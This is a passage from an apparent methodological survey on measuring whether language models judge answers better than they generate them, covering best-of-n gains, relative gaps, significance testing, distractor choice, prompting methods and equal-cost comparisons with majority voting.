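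The relative gap doesn't isolate the quality of the judge, though. In the table, it almost quadruples from left to right with the same judge. Song and colleagues found that, with some ways of judging, the relative gap rises steadily with the computation spent on pre-training. But larger models also answer better, and with the fixed judge from the table, an increase in answer accuracy from 11 to 75 percent would by itself raise the relative gap from about 0.18 to 0.60. Better answers could therefore explain part of the trend, but not all of it, because the smallest models had gaps around zero and so must have been poor judges.

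The definition divides question by question and then averages, so the gap and the relative gap can have opposite signs. Suppose a filter lowers the share of correct answers on one question from 90 to 85 percent and raises it on another from 10 to 20 percent. The average gap is +2.5 points, but the relative gaps are −0.50 and +0.11, which average −0.19. Song and colleagues found opposite signs when they tested Qwen-2 1.5B on small sudoku puzzles, with a gap of +0.04 points and a relative gap of −0.61 percent. The relative gap is also undefined for any question the model always gets right, because the formula would divide by zero.

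A published relative gap is worth checking against the simpler calculation, which divides the gap by the error rate. For Qwen-1.5 72B on GSM8K, Song and colleagues report an answer accuracy of 74.55 percent and a gap of 3.55 points when the judge reasons before giving a yes-or-no verdict. Dividing 3.55 by the error rate of 25.45 gives 0.14, but the published relative gap is 0.22, as can happen when the division is done for each question. When the score is instead the probability of "Correct", one threshold gives a gap of 4.75 points, and simple division gives 0.187, which matches the published figure. For this way of judging, the two calculations agree to within rounding across the Qwen-1.5, Qwen-2 and Llama-2 models in the same table. This suggests that the relative gaps for the two ways of judging were calculated differently, in which case comparing them directly would be a mistake.

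### When questions differ in difficulty

The formulas so far assume that p is the same for every question, which is rarely true. If half the questions have p = 0.9 and the other half p = 0.1, the model is right 50 percent of the time overall, but the best-of-2 gain with a = 0.8 is 5.4 points, because that is the gain on each half. Using the overall accuracy in the formula would give 15. In general, if the judge is equally good on all questions, the correct gain is

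(2a−1) × (p̄(1−p̄) − v),

where p̄ is the average of p over the questions and v is its variance.

Problems in real benchmarks can vary widely in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96 percent of the time. The measured solve rates give only 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Even a perfect judge can do almost nothing for these 44, so researchers should calculate the gain for each question and then average.

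The value of a should also come from pairs of answers to the same question, so that a judge can't score higher by recognising easy questions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for models to fix, Iyengar found that the judge ranked a correct answer above a wrong one 79 percent of the time in the pooled data, but only 75 percent within the same task. Using the pooled figure raises 2a−1 from 0.50 to 0.58, which would overstate the best-of-2 gain by about a sixth.

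The assumption that samples are independent is safer when the model writes each answer from scratch. It fails if the model has its earlier answers in context or generates an answer meant to differ from them, and researchers then have to count the mixed pairs directly.

### Why a gap can be close to zero

The gap is close to zero when the judge is poor, but also when the answers are too alike to choose between. Song and colleagues give the example of greedy decoding, in which a model always takes its most likely next piece of text. All its answers to a question are then identical, and no filter can improve them. When they lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of text is, from 0.7 to 0.5, self-improvement became less pronounced, which they attribute to less varied answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) similarly concludes from a mathematical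 analysis that how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible result depends on both the judge's error rates and how well the generator's answers cover the good ones.

Researchers can tell these cases apart by reporting how much a perfect judge would have gained from the same answers. Saunders and colleagues did this for their four synthetic tasks by plotting the result of best-of-2 with the checking program as the judge. For right-or-wrong answers, dividing the measured best-of-2 gain by the perfect judge's gain gives exactly 2a−1. In the table above, this ratio is always 0.6: 5.4/9 at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, and 15/25 at p = 0.5. If the perfect judge also gains almost nothing, the experiment reveals little about the real judge, and the researcher needs other questions or more varied answers.

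The average gain can also be near zero because large effects cancel out, with the judge helping on some questions and picking a popular wrong answer on others. A plot of the gain for each question would show this.

### Critique on the same scale

The best-of-2 formula also covers critique as the 2022 experiment scored it, where a is now the chance that the critiques lead the human to the right answer in a mixed pair. In the opening example, the model's critiques named a real flaw in 20 of the 40 flawed summaries. Suppose the human dismisses every objection to a sound summary. The critiques then expose the flawed summary in half of the mixed pairs, and the human picks at random in the rest. This gives a = 0.75 and raises the share of sound summaries from 60 to 72 percent.

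The judge in that example accepted 90 percent of the sound summaries and rejected 70 percent of the flawed ones, so a = 0.80 and the share rises to 74.4 percent. The generation–critique gap is 12 points, the generation–discrimination gap is 14.4 and the discrimination–critique gap is 2.4. The discrimination–critique gap equals 2p(1−p) times the difference between the two values of a, so it shrinks as answers become very good or very bad, even if that difference stays the same. With the same two values of a, the gap would be only 0.9 points at p = 0.9.

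This way of scoring leaves out much of what makes a critique useful. The quality of the critiques doesn't affect the score when both answers are wrong, although a user about to receive a wrong answer needs a good critique most. When only one answer is wrong, its critique doesn't have to name the main flaw. If the summary that omits Minecraft also has a clumsy sentence, a fair complaint about that sentence may be enough for the user to keep the other summary. The score also gives no credit for helping someone repair an answer. As the 2022 experiment showed, the human check also gives critiques an advantage over direct judgements.

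### How uncertain a measured gap is

A gap of two or three points may be due to chance even with more than a thousand questions. Jiang and colleagues use McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where the randomly picked answer and the model's choice differ in correctness. Suppose that, out of 1,319 questions, the size of their GSM8K test set, only the model's choice is correct on 150 and only the random pick is correct on 120. The gap is 30/1,319, or 2.3 points. Its standard error is roughly √270/1,319, or 1.2 points, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 4.7 points. If the counts were 300 and 270, the gap would be the same, but the interval would run from about −1.3 to 5.8 points.

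Jiang and colleagues tested whether they could rule out a gap of zero or less, and in 54 of their 56 experiments they could not. This does not show that there is no gap. On GSM8K, for example, LLaMA-2 70B gained 2.2 points from choosing, with a p-value of 0.12, meaning that a gain at least this large would occur about 12 percent of the time if the true gap were zero. The result is compatible with both a useful gain and no gain, which a confidence interval would show more clearly than the label "not significant".

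Comparing the model's choice with the average of all four candidates, instead of one picked at random, removes some of the noise. Repeating the judgement also helps if the verdicts vary. Song and colleagues normally collected one verdict per answer, but in a small check they collected 64 for each of eight answers per question, and the larger models almost always repeated their verdict. For such models, it is probably better to use the computation for more questions.

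Questions that share a source need more care. Saunders and colleagues had several questions about each passage, so an unusual passage could affect several results at once. They calculated many of their error bars by bootstrapping over passages. They repeatedly drew a new set of passages from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and measured how much the result varied.

More data doesn't remove every error. If a researcher tries several thresholds and reports the best one on the same questions, the gap tends to be too large, because the chosen threshold partly fits the quirks of those questions. Choosing the threshold on separate questions avoids this. Relative gaps also magnify small errors when accuracy is near 100 percent. At 99 percent accuracy, an error of half a percentage point in the gap changes the relative gap by 0.5.

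## Choosing the answers to be judged

The examples in the last section used a judge that accepts correct and wrong answers at fixed rates. In practice those rates depend on the answers it judges, so researchers first have to decide where the answers come from. For the Minecraft story, they could ask the model to judge summaries it wrote itself, about 40 percent of which leave out the video game. They could use summaries by other models, which may make different mistakes. Or they could place a labeler's correct summary among wrong ones, called distractors. Nearly any model will find the correct summary if the distractors describe a pirate ship, but many will struggle if the distractors differ from it only by leaving out the game.

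Two papers that question whether models judge better than they generate made different choices here, and their conclusions depend on those choices.

### Picking a known right answer

*The Generative AI Paradox* tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 datasets, including dialogues, news summaries and common-sense questions. It measured generation by having the models write responses and asking crowd workers whether each was acceptable. It measured discrimination by having the models pick the human-written reference response from a set of candidates.

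People took the same multiple-choice tests. For the human generation score, workers rated the reference responses, so different people did the writing and the judging. This is a weakness because the hypothesis is about what to expect from a person who generates as well as the model does.

The researchers counted a dataset in favour of their hypothesis if a model did at least as well as people at generating but worse at judging. At least one of the two models met this criterion on 10 of the 13 datasets, and both did on 7.

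These counts don't show that the models judged worse than they generated. In the paper's image experiments, for example, models picked the image that matched a description more accurately than the image generator Midjourney produced one. The researchers still counted this result in favour of the paradox, because people picked more accurately than the models and presumably could not have drawn the images. Comparing models with people has the advantage that both face the same chance level on the multiple-choice test, but it measures something different from the gaps in the 2022 experiment.

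The judging scores also depended heavily on the distractors. For two datasets, the researchers wrote easy distractors that were far from the topic and hard ones that were subtly wrong. On XSUM, a collection of news summaries, GPT-4 picked the right summary 100 percent of the time among easy distractors and 19 percent among hard ones. Random guessing among five or fewer options would score at least 20 percent, so the hard distractors may have drawn GPT-4 away from the right summary. People were accurate with both sets.

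GPT-4's ability to write summaries was the same in both tests, so the choice of distractors alone can determine whether judging looks easier or harder than generating. It is also unclear how often GPT-4 makes the subtle mistakes in the hard distractors. If it rarely makes them, the 19 percent is weak evidence of how well it would choose between its own summaries.

Distractors can also make a test too easy in ways that are hard to see. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) shows that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, beat chance on multiple-choice questions when they see only the options. They sometimes infer the missing question or notice that one option is more specific than the rest. A researcher can roughly estimate how much of the score comes from such clues by running the test once without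 the questions.

### Questions about a model's own text

*The Generative AI Paradox* includes a second test, in which a model writes a text and then answers multiple-choice questions about it. With XSUM, for example, the researchers gave the model a summary, had it write a matching article, and asked it which of several summaries fitted the article best. They used only texts that people had checked and found correct.

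The models often chose the wrong answers to questions about their own texts, and people did better on the same questions. The researchers assumed that people would answer almost perfectly about texts they had written themselves, but did not test this. In one example, GPT-4 wrote about friends who spent years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that the story mentions only one sketched design, when the expected answer was "many". The mistake is understandable because the story later describes one particular sketch.

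This tests reading more than judging. The researchers removed incorrect texts beforehand, so the results can't show whether a model would detect its own mistakes. They could help explain why a judge fails, though, because a model that loses track of what a text contains will probably also miss flaws in it.

### Choosing among a model's own samples

Jiang and colleagues point out that a model may rarely produce the known right answer itself. That answer would then rarely be among the options when a model improves by choosing among its own answers. They therefore had each model choose among four of its own answers and measured the result with DG-DIFF, the best-of-4 gain from the previous section.

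They tested 14 models, the newest from 2024, on four sets of questions. Besides GSM8K, they used TriviaQA, which asks for general knowledge, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer truthfully. The fourth set, MT-Bench, contains 160 open-ended requests, and GPT-4 rated the responses from 0 to 10. The last column of the table below averages the results for four models that the paper lists among the strongest: LLaMA-3 70B, its instruction-tuned version, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo.

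| Questions | Average gap | Models with a positive gap | Average gap of four strong models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.76 points | 7 of 14 | +0.88 points |
| TriviaQA | −0.99 points | 8 of 14 | +1.13 points |
| MT-Bench (0–10 scale) | −0.06 | 5 of 13 | +0.17 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.06 points | 8 of 14 | +0.45 points |

The negative averages on GSM8K and TriviaQA come from a few poor results. On TriviaQA, LLaMA-2 7B dropped from 37.1 to 20.2 percent when it chose among its own answers, and without this model the average would be +0.2. An appendix shows that the model failed to name a valid option 25.8 percent of the time and then received the score of its worst answer. If those questions were of average difficulty for the model, this rule could account for up to about 10 of the 17 points it lost. On GSM8K, the three LLaMA-2 Chat models lost between 2.8 and 5.9 points, and without them the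 average would be +0.3.

### What the significance tests can show

Jiang and colleagues made "not better at discriminating" their null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data clearly contradict it, and treated the failure to reject it as support. This is weak support, because a gap that isn't statistically significant can still be compatible with a useful gain.

To support the claim that choosing brings no useful gain, they would have had to name the smallest useful gain and show that the data rule it out. They could have done this for large gains. If the TriviaQA results cover all 17,944 questions listed, a gain of more than five points is very unlikely for any of the 14 models.

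The paper also reports its tests inconsistently. According to the text, p-values were above 0.05 in 54 of 56 experiments, but according to the table's caption, the same 54 were below 0.05. The text must be right about the direction, because a p-value below 0.05 would have rejected the hypothesis. The count of 56 is also wrong, because the table has only 55 results. The researchers left out GPT-4-turbo on MT-Bench to keep GPT-4 from rating itself. The table includes 29 p-values, two of them below 0.05, and omits the rest because a negative gap can't reject the hypothesis.

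Some of the p-values also look too high. LLaMA-2 13B gained 1.4 points on TriviaQA, or about 250 questions, with a reported p-value of 0.07. Even if its choice and the random pick had differed in correctness on every question, McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.03. The researchers may have tested fewer questions than they list, or calculated the p-values another way. Either way, the count of two significant results may be too low.

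For the four strong models, 14 of 15 gaps are positive. If choosing made no difference and each gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, at least 14 would be positive about once in 2,000 times. This figure overstates the evidence, because Jiang and colleagues singled out these models after seeing the results. The table also gives both versions of LLaMA-3 70B identical scores on TriviaQA, which could be a copying error. Still, the stronger models most likely gained a little from choosing, and Jiang and colleagues note that stronger models tend to have larger gaps.

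The gains may be small partly because the answers to choose from differed little. In the paper's illustration, the four answers to a question about Prohibition are "Utah", "Utah (State)", "State of Utah" and "Miami". GPT-4-turbo already answered 93.6 percent of the GSM8K questions correctly, so a perfect judge could have added at most 6.4 points. The model gained 0.7 points, at least a tenth of what was possible. The main table doesn't show how much a perfect judge would have gained from the same answers, so we can't tell how far poor judgement explains each small gain.

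### Easier wrong answers

Jiang and colleagues also made the wrong answers easier to spot. On TriviaQA, they replaced each wrong answer with the right answer to some other question. On GSM8K, they multiplied or divided the wrong results by 100. The gap between judging and generating grew for every model tested on GSM8K, and on TriviaQA judging now beat generating by a large margin.

The replacements made the judge's task easier without changing the number of right answers, so random picks scored the same as before. A model that is asked for a US state can reject the name of a composer without being able to identify the right state. The original results are therefore hard to read as evidence of a basic limit of language models. The models could choose well when the wrong answers were obviously wrong, but their own mistakes were usually hard for them to rule out.

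In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues had models revise their own work and then choose between the old and new versions. Across five tasks, such as writing acronyms or making code more readable, the models preferred the revision between 46.5 and 58.7 percent of the time. They take this as further evidence against the idea that models are better at discriminating between answers than at generating them. But without an independent measure of which version was better, a preference near 50 percent could mean that the model judged poorly or that the revisions changed little.

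### Models with a different kind of pre-training

Jiang and colleagues suspected that learning to predict the next piece of text favours generation, so they also ran the experiment on two models pre-trained mainly to restore missing or damaged stretches of text. By choosing among its answers, Flan-T5-XXL gained 5.8 points on TriviaQA and 6.0 on TruthfulQA, and Flan-UL2 gained 4.2 and 4.8. The tests rejected the null hypothesis for both models on these two sets of questions. The gains on GSM8K were about one point or less, and on MT-Bench one model gained slightly and the other lost slightly.

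Jiang and colleagues caution against firm conclusions about the cause because the models' pre-training also differed in other ways. The Flan models' later fine-tuning may also have contributed, since it used a large collection of tasks, many of them classification and multiple-choice questions, which resemble the judging test. With only two such models, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

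### Newer reasoning models

Later studies have tried all three sources of answers on reasoning models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, sudoku and factual knowledge. Each judge assessed its own answers, those of related models and those of models from other families. Their measure of success is the same as the generation–verification gap, though they give it a different name.

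The gap was largest when models judged answers from other families. It was smallest when they judged their own answers, and close to zero for the reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. Lu and colleagues suspect that a separate judgement adds little for reasoning models because these models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's answers and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2 percent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

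Differences in accuracy may explain part of this result. Answers from other models are on average weaker than a strong model's own, and the same judge can produce a larger gap on weaker answers, as in the table in the previous section. But accuracy can't explain all of it, because Lu and colleagues also found that better solvers accepted more of the incorrect answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

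Not every study finds a small gap when a model judges its own answers. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports that the judge's choice among several candidates typically beat a single answer, whether the candidates came from the same model or another. Many models miss errors in their own output that they would correct elsewhere, but *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) finds that this difference is small or even reversed in reasoning models.

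Whether the judge sees the reasoning behind an answer may matter more than who wrote it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), models passed their own answers about as often as another model's answers shown with the reasoning, but the pass rate for answers shown without it differed much more. Researchers therefore have to decide whether an "answer" includes its reasoning, and apply the same rule to every source they compare.

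Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, paired models' own answers with known right ones. The models had to write like someone in a particular setting between 1831 and 1930, such as an Indian historian in the 1920s, and the right answers came from texts of the period. Each model then chose between the authentic text and its own answers that had scored below 0.5 out of 1. The reasoning models picked the authentic text 71 to 84 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

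Underwood and colleagues describe this result as at odds with *The Generative AI Paradox*. They suggest that reasoning models may have changed the balance between generating and judging, or that historical writing may be unusually hard to produce and easy to criticize. But their choice of answers also made the test easier. They used only answers that another language model had already scored poorly, which left out the close calls. The models' prose was also recognisably different from human writing, so a judge could pick the authentic text by its style. The result doesn't contradict the paradox as originally defined, because that definition compares models with people, and nobody measured how well people do on these questions.

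Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, did include people, and their results suggest the opposite. They damaged the reasoning in correct solutions to mathematics problems without changing the final answer. They removed a fact from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or had a model write a circular argument. The nine reasoning models they tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, solved at least 94.7 percent of the original problems but recognised only 25.2 percent (o1) to 83.4 percent (Claude Fable 5) of the damaged solutions as flawed. The 195 human participants solved 80.8 percent of their problems and recognised 74.5 percent of the damaged solutions.

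The same models correctly graded at least 90.5 percent of the fully correct solutions and at least 97.4 percent of those where both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. A model can grade both kinds by solving the problem itself and comparing final answers, but this doesn't work when the final answer is right and the reasoning is wrong.

The comparison with people is less certain. People worked only on GSM8K problems, while the models also faced harder competition problems, on which they graded worse. People were also close to chance on solutions with a missing step, and whether such solutions count as flawed is partly a matter of convention. The contrast between the sets of solutions is stronger evidence because it comes from the same models.

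A filter can also change which answers the model has to judge. *When Reasoning Beats Scale* (Anjum, 2025) concludes that a small reasoning model is better at judging database queries than at writing them. But on a fixed set of queries, the model ranked a correct query above a wrong one only 51.3 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The figure rose to 78.5 percent when a program checked which queries would run, but the five other models also scored between 76 and 80 percent with this check, so the program was doing most of the judging.

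### Which answers to use

To find out whether a model can improve its output by choosing among its own answers, or produce its own training data, a developer should test it on its own samples, generated with the same prompt and sampling temperature as in actual use. It helps to group the questions by how many candidate answers are right, as *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) does with sets of three. In sets of that size, only the questions with one or two right answers show how well the model judges.

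If a judge will review other models' work, it is better to test it on other models' answers. This also helps when comparing judges, because they can all assess the same set. If each judge sees only its own answers, the model that writes the best answers may look like the worst judge, because its mistakes are the fewest and subtlest. To find out whether a model treats its own answers differently from other models' answers, a researcher has to match the two sets for accuracy and, as far as possible, for the kinds of mistakes they contain.

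Mixing a known right answer with distractors is the best way to test whether a judge can recognise a particular kind of mistake. It also works for questions that the model never answers correctly, where its own samples would contain no right answer to choose. The score measures how well the judge recognises the right answer among those distractors, and researchers should report it separately for easy and hard ones. If the score is meant to predict how the judge will do in practice, the distractors should be wrong answers that models have given.

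When the reasoning matters as well as the answer, as in a proof or a student's homework, the test should include solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Models rarely produce enough of these, so researchers usually have to construct them and have people check that each flaw is real.

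## Asking for the judgement and matching the effort

How researchers ask for a judgement can decide whether the gap they measure is positive or negative. Filtering by the probability of "Correct" gave a gap as low as −5.6 points for Qwen-1.5 14B on GSM8K. When Song and colleagues had the same model write a short justification before a yes-or-no verdict, the gap was +1.8 points.

Their experiment compares several ways of asking for a judgement across many models. They drew 128 answers to each problem from each model and collected one judgement per answer. They used base models, which developers have pre-trained but not trained further, and put four worked examples in the prompt to show the models what to do. Later training could have confused the comparison, since some developers already train their models on answers the models themselves picked.

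The method that takes the least compute has the model answer with one word, "Correct" or "Incorrect", and converts the probabilities of the two words into a score, as the 2022 experiment did for critiqueability. In two other methods, the model justifies its judgement in up to 50 words and then gives either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In a tournament, the model compares answers two at a time and the winner of each pair advances, so five rounds reduce 32 answers to one.

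The table gives the generation–verification gap on GSM8K, in percentage points, for four models of the same family.

| Model | Probability of "Correct" | Yes or no after reasoning | Score after reasoning | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 7B | +7.42 | +4.07 | +1.84 | +3.59 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | −5.61 | +1.79 | +1.69 | +3.16 |
| Qwen-1.5 32B | −1.98 | +3.07 | +1.84 | −1.03 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | +4.75 | +3.55 | +2.47 | +6.40 |

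The reasoned judgements are steadier. They gave a positive gap for every medium-sized and large model that Song and colleagues tested, and Lu and colleagues had their judges reason before giving a yes-or-no verdict because of this steadiness. For Llama-3.1 70B, however, the reasoned verdict gave a smaller gap (3.3 points) than the probability of "Correct" (6.8 points).

The methods in the columns also keep different shares of the answers. The threshold for the probability of "Correct" keeps roughly the best fifth of the answers to each problem, and the tournament keeps about 3 percent. A yes-or-no verdict keeps everything the judge accepts. A stricter filter can produce a larger gap with the same judge, so the comparison would be fairer if each method kept the same share.

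When Song and colleagues asked models to score their own answers, the most common score was 10 for every model they plotted. They interpret this as bias towards the models' own answers. However, they told the judge to give a 10 if the answer and its derivation were both correct, and a strong model's answers mostly are. Scores for wrong answers would be better evidence of bias. In any case, scores do little to rank answers if most of them get a 10.

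### Combining judgements

The methods often disagreed about individual answers, which suggests that they make different mistakes. Song and colleagues therefore tried keeping only the answers that passed two or three of the filters. These are the gaps for the Qwen-2 models on GSM8K, again in percentage points:

| Filters | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Correct" | 3.39 | 5.27 | 4.66 | 2.38 |
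| Yes or no | 0.21 | 1.26 | 2.36 | 2.51 |
| Score | 0.64 | 2.78 | 1.97 | 2.08 |
| Probability and yes or no | 3.12 | 5.08 | 5.24 | 3.21 |
| Probability and score | 3.01 | 7.68 | 4.96 | 3.13 |
| Yes or no and score | 0.72 | 3.15 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| All three | 3.11 | 7.61 | 5.46 | 3.65 |

For the two larger models, every combination did better than any of its parts, but adding the yes-or-no verdict to the probability made the result slightly worse for the two smaller ones. Some of the gains may come from keeping fewer answers. To rule this out, a researcher could tighten the best single filter until it keeps as few answers as the combination.

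Combining different models can help much more. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, used 33 judges to choose among 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. Some judges were ordinary language models, and others were reward models, which developers train to score answers. Their method, Weaver, gives more weight to judges that appear more accurate, which it estimates mainly from how the judges' verdicts agree. On average over four sets of questions, Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7 percent of the time. Choosing the most common answer was right 72.2 percent of the time, and using an unweighted average of ten highly ranked reward models was right 69.1 percent of the time.

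Weaver's estimates assume that the judges make their mistakes independently, but models with similar training may not. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use "generation-verification gap" to mean how far the judge falls short of a perfect one, which is 4.2 points for Weaver.

### Comparing, repeating and training

Comparing two answers may be easier than judging one, because their differences suggest where to look for a mistake. But it can take many comparisons. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, although a knockout tournament needs only 15 matches. *$V_1$* (2026) introduces a method in which the model sees two answers together and rates each from 1 to 10, within a fixed budget of comparisons. This method consistently chose better answers than rating them one at a time did on the same budget.

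In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) combined repeated verdicts with comparisons. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, write 200 answers to each question and judge each answer up to 50 times. If the best answers scored almost the same, the model compared them in pairs. On 500 competition problems from MATH, selecting answers by repeated verdicts alone got 457 right, fewer than the 460 from taking the most common answer. Adding the comparisons raised the total to 467.

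In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models to judge their own answers, and found that an untrained judge could need up to 16 times as much computation to do equally well. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the training examples with access to the correct solutions, so some of the trained judge's skill may come from GPT-4o. This is fine for someone who just wants a good judge, but the result no longer compares two abilities that the original model already had.

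The benefit also depends on the task. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tests a trained judge on questions whose sampled answers include both correct and incorrect ones. On Countdown, a number puzzle, choosing the most common answer was wrong 24.7 percent of the time, while the trained judge was wrong 3.1 percent of the time. On GSM8K there was little difference overall. Where the most common answer was correct, the judge sometimes picked a different one, which lowered its accuracy to 92.7 percent.

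### When the judge solves the problem again

A judge that is allowed to reason at length can solve the problem from scratch and check whether its result matches the answer it was given. This produces a positive gap without any skill at finding mistakes. Suppose a model solves a problem 60 percent of the time and its wrong answers are all different. A judge that solves the problem again accepts 60 percent of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 80 percent.

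If the model always makes the same mistake when it goes wrong, the judge repeats it 40 percent of the time. The judge then accepts 60 percent of the correct answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy drops to 60 percent. Filtering still raises the share of correct answers from 60 to 69 percent.

In both cases, the researcher could have got the same result by sampling a second answer and keeping only answers that agree. The natural comparison is therefore majority voting, also called self-consistency, which samples many answers and returns the most common one. Voting needs no judge, but it needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so it doesn't work directly for summaries or essays.

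When the judge is a different model, it may simply be better at the task. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests for this by running the judge a second time without the candidate answers. Its Selection Increment is the judge's accuracy when choosing minus its accuracy when answering alone. The experiments use multiple-choice questions about videos, and the judge watches the video again before it decides.

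Seeing candidate answers didn't help the judge Muse Spark 1.1 on a set of questions called TempCompass. It chose the right answer 87.2 percent of the time, eight points better than voting, which would normally count as good judging. But it scored about one point higher when it answered without seeing the candidates. A developer could have used Muse to answer the questions and saved the cost of generating candidates.

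A large Selection Increment doesn't mean the model is a good judge either. On Video-Holmes, a harder set, the small model Phi-3.5-V answered 32.5 percent of the questions correctly by itself and 51.8 percent when it chose among candidates, an increment of 19.3 points. Voting among the same candidates got 58.9 percent. A weak judge can gain a lot from candidates because a better model wrote them. Researchers need to compare the judge's choices with its own answers, to see whether the candidates help it, and with voting, to see whether it chooses better than a vote does.

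### Comparing at equal cost

Many comparisons give the judge and the vote the same number of answers, which leaves out the cost of judging. Singhi and colleagues count this cost as

C = S(1 + λV),

where S is the number of answers, V is the number of judgements per answer, and λ is the length of a judgement relative to an answer. With 4 answers, 32 judgements of each and λ = 2, the cost is 4 × 65 = 260 units. The same computation would pay for a vote among 260 answers.

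With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the trained judge needed a quarter as many answers to match voting. With equal computation, however, voting did better. Judging needed eight times as much computation to match the best result from voting, and with 128 times as much it did 3.8 percent better. Singhi and colleagues found the same pattern with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. There, judging needed four times as much computation to match voting and 16 times as much to do 2.5 percent better.

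These improvements are uncertain because the tests were small. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, a 70-billion-parameter model gained 2.5 percent from judging with 256 times the computation. The test had 64 questions, so the gain is about two questions. The results on when voting takes less computation than judging are more convincing because they hold across several models and tasks.

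Voting stopped improving at around 128 answers on MATH. Beyond that point, judging can be worthwhile even if it is very inefficient, because more votes don't help. Zhao and colleagues describe an AIME problem that Gemini attempted 200 times, answering "1" 124 times and the correct "601" only once. More votes are unlikely to fix this, but the judge passed the correct solution 98 percent of the time and no other answer more than 76 percent of the time.

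On 15 AIME problems, Zhao and colleagues got 8 right with this method and 4 by voting among the same 200 answers. The judgements took about 130 million tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, which they estimate would cost $650, while the 200 answers took at most 1.6 million. The budgets were very unequal, but voting among 10,000 answers did no better than voting among 50, so a larger budget would probably not have let voting catch up. Weaver also reports that its method keeps improving well beyond the budget at which voting levels off.

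The result can also depend on which tokens researchers count. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a system that rewrites an answer as a chain of steps and has language models check each one. For each problem, the system wrote as much text as about 8 ordinary answers. Including the text it had to read, the total was equivalent to about 19 answers.

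On 100 GPQA questions, the system accepted an answer in 35 percent of attempts, and 87.6 percent of those answers were correct. Voting among eight answers, and responding only when enough of them agreed, gave 82.9 percent correct at the same response rate. The difference of 4.8 points has a 95 percent interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better. Comparing the system only with a single answer, which was correct 56.3 percent of the time, would probably have made checking the steps look very valuable.

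Comparing at equal total cost is right for someone deciding how to spend a budget. To compare the abilities themselves, researchers should also let the model think for about as long when it answers as when it judges. Otherwise a positive gap may only show that more thinking helps.

### Checking the order and the replies

Some judges favour an answer because of its position. In the tournaments run by Song and colleagues, the models preferred the first answer of a pair 56 percent of the time on average, which the team doesn't consider a serious bias. A judge would reach 56 percent if it always picked the first answer in 12 percent of comparisons and had no preference for either position in the rest. Opposite biases can also cancel out in the average. A better check is to show every pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins twice. For longer lists, researchers can shuffle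 the options. *Selecting or Solving?* reports that its weakest judge tended to choose by position on one set of questions.

A failed reply can look like a rejection. Gupta and colleagues examined a run of 100 problems, of which 88 finished without a technical error. In 52 of those 88, the system never wrote a valid chain of steps, so no judge saw the answer. The system still recorded these answers as not accepted, which makes the judges look very strict if a reader sees only the totals. The remedy is to count acceptances, rejections and failures separately, then calculate the gap twice, once without the failures and once with them counted as rejections. If the two results differ much, the gap depends on how well the model follows the format.

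A judge asked to choose may also give an answer that isn't among the candidates. *Selecting or Solving?* found that this happened at rates from under 1 percent to about 13 percent. If such an answer is correct, the judge has solved the question without selecting a candidate, so evaluators should report the score both with and without these cases.

### Checking the wording and the answer key

Asking "What is wrong with this answer?" suggests that something is wrong. Milder hints can matter too. Song and colleagues told the model to "be critical" when they asked for a reasoned verdict but not when they asked for the probability of "Correct", so the two methods differed in wording as well as reasoning.

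Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, and a stricter prompt lowers these rates to 75 and 15 percent. Balanced accuracy is 80 percent with both prompts. But if 60 percent of all the answers are correct, the share of correct answers among those accepted rises from 82 to 88 percent, so the generation–verification gap grows by six points. Researchers can detect this effect of wording by asking about the same answers in opposite ways, such as "Is this correct?" and "Does this contain a mistake?", and reporting both acceptance rates for each wording.

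Other changes to the prompt can also affect how well the judge tells correct answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues normally told the model to rewrite a solution as a formal proof before checking it. On AIME problems, it then misjudged 7 percent of correct solutions and 7 percent of wrong ones, compared with 11 and 12 percent without the rewriting. The size of this difference is uncertain because they tested only 120 solutions to six problems. Still, measuring the gap with a single prompt may understate how well the model can judge.

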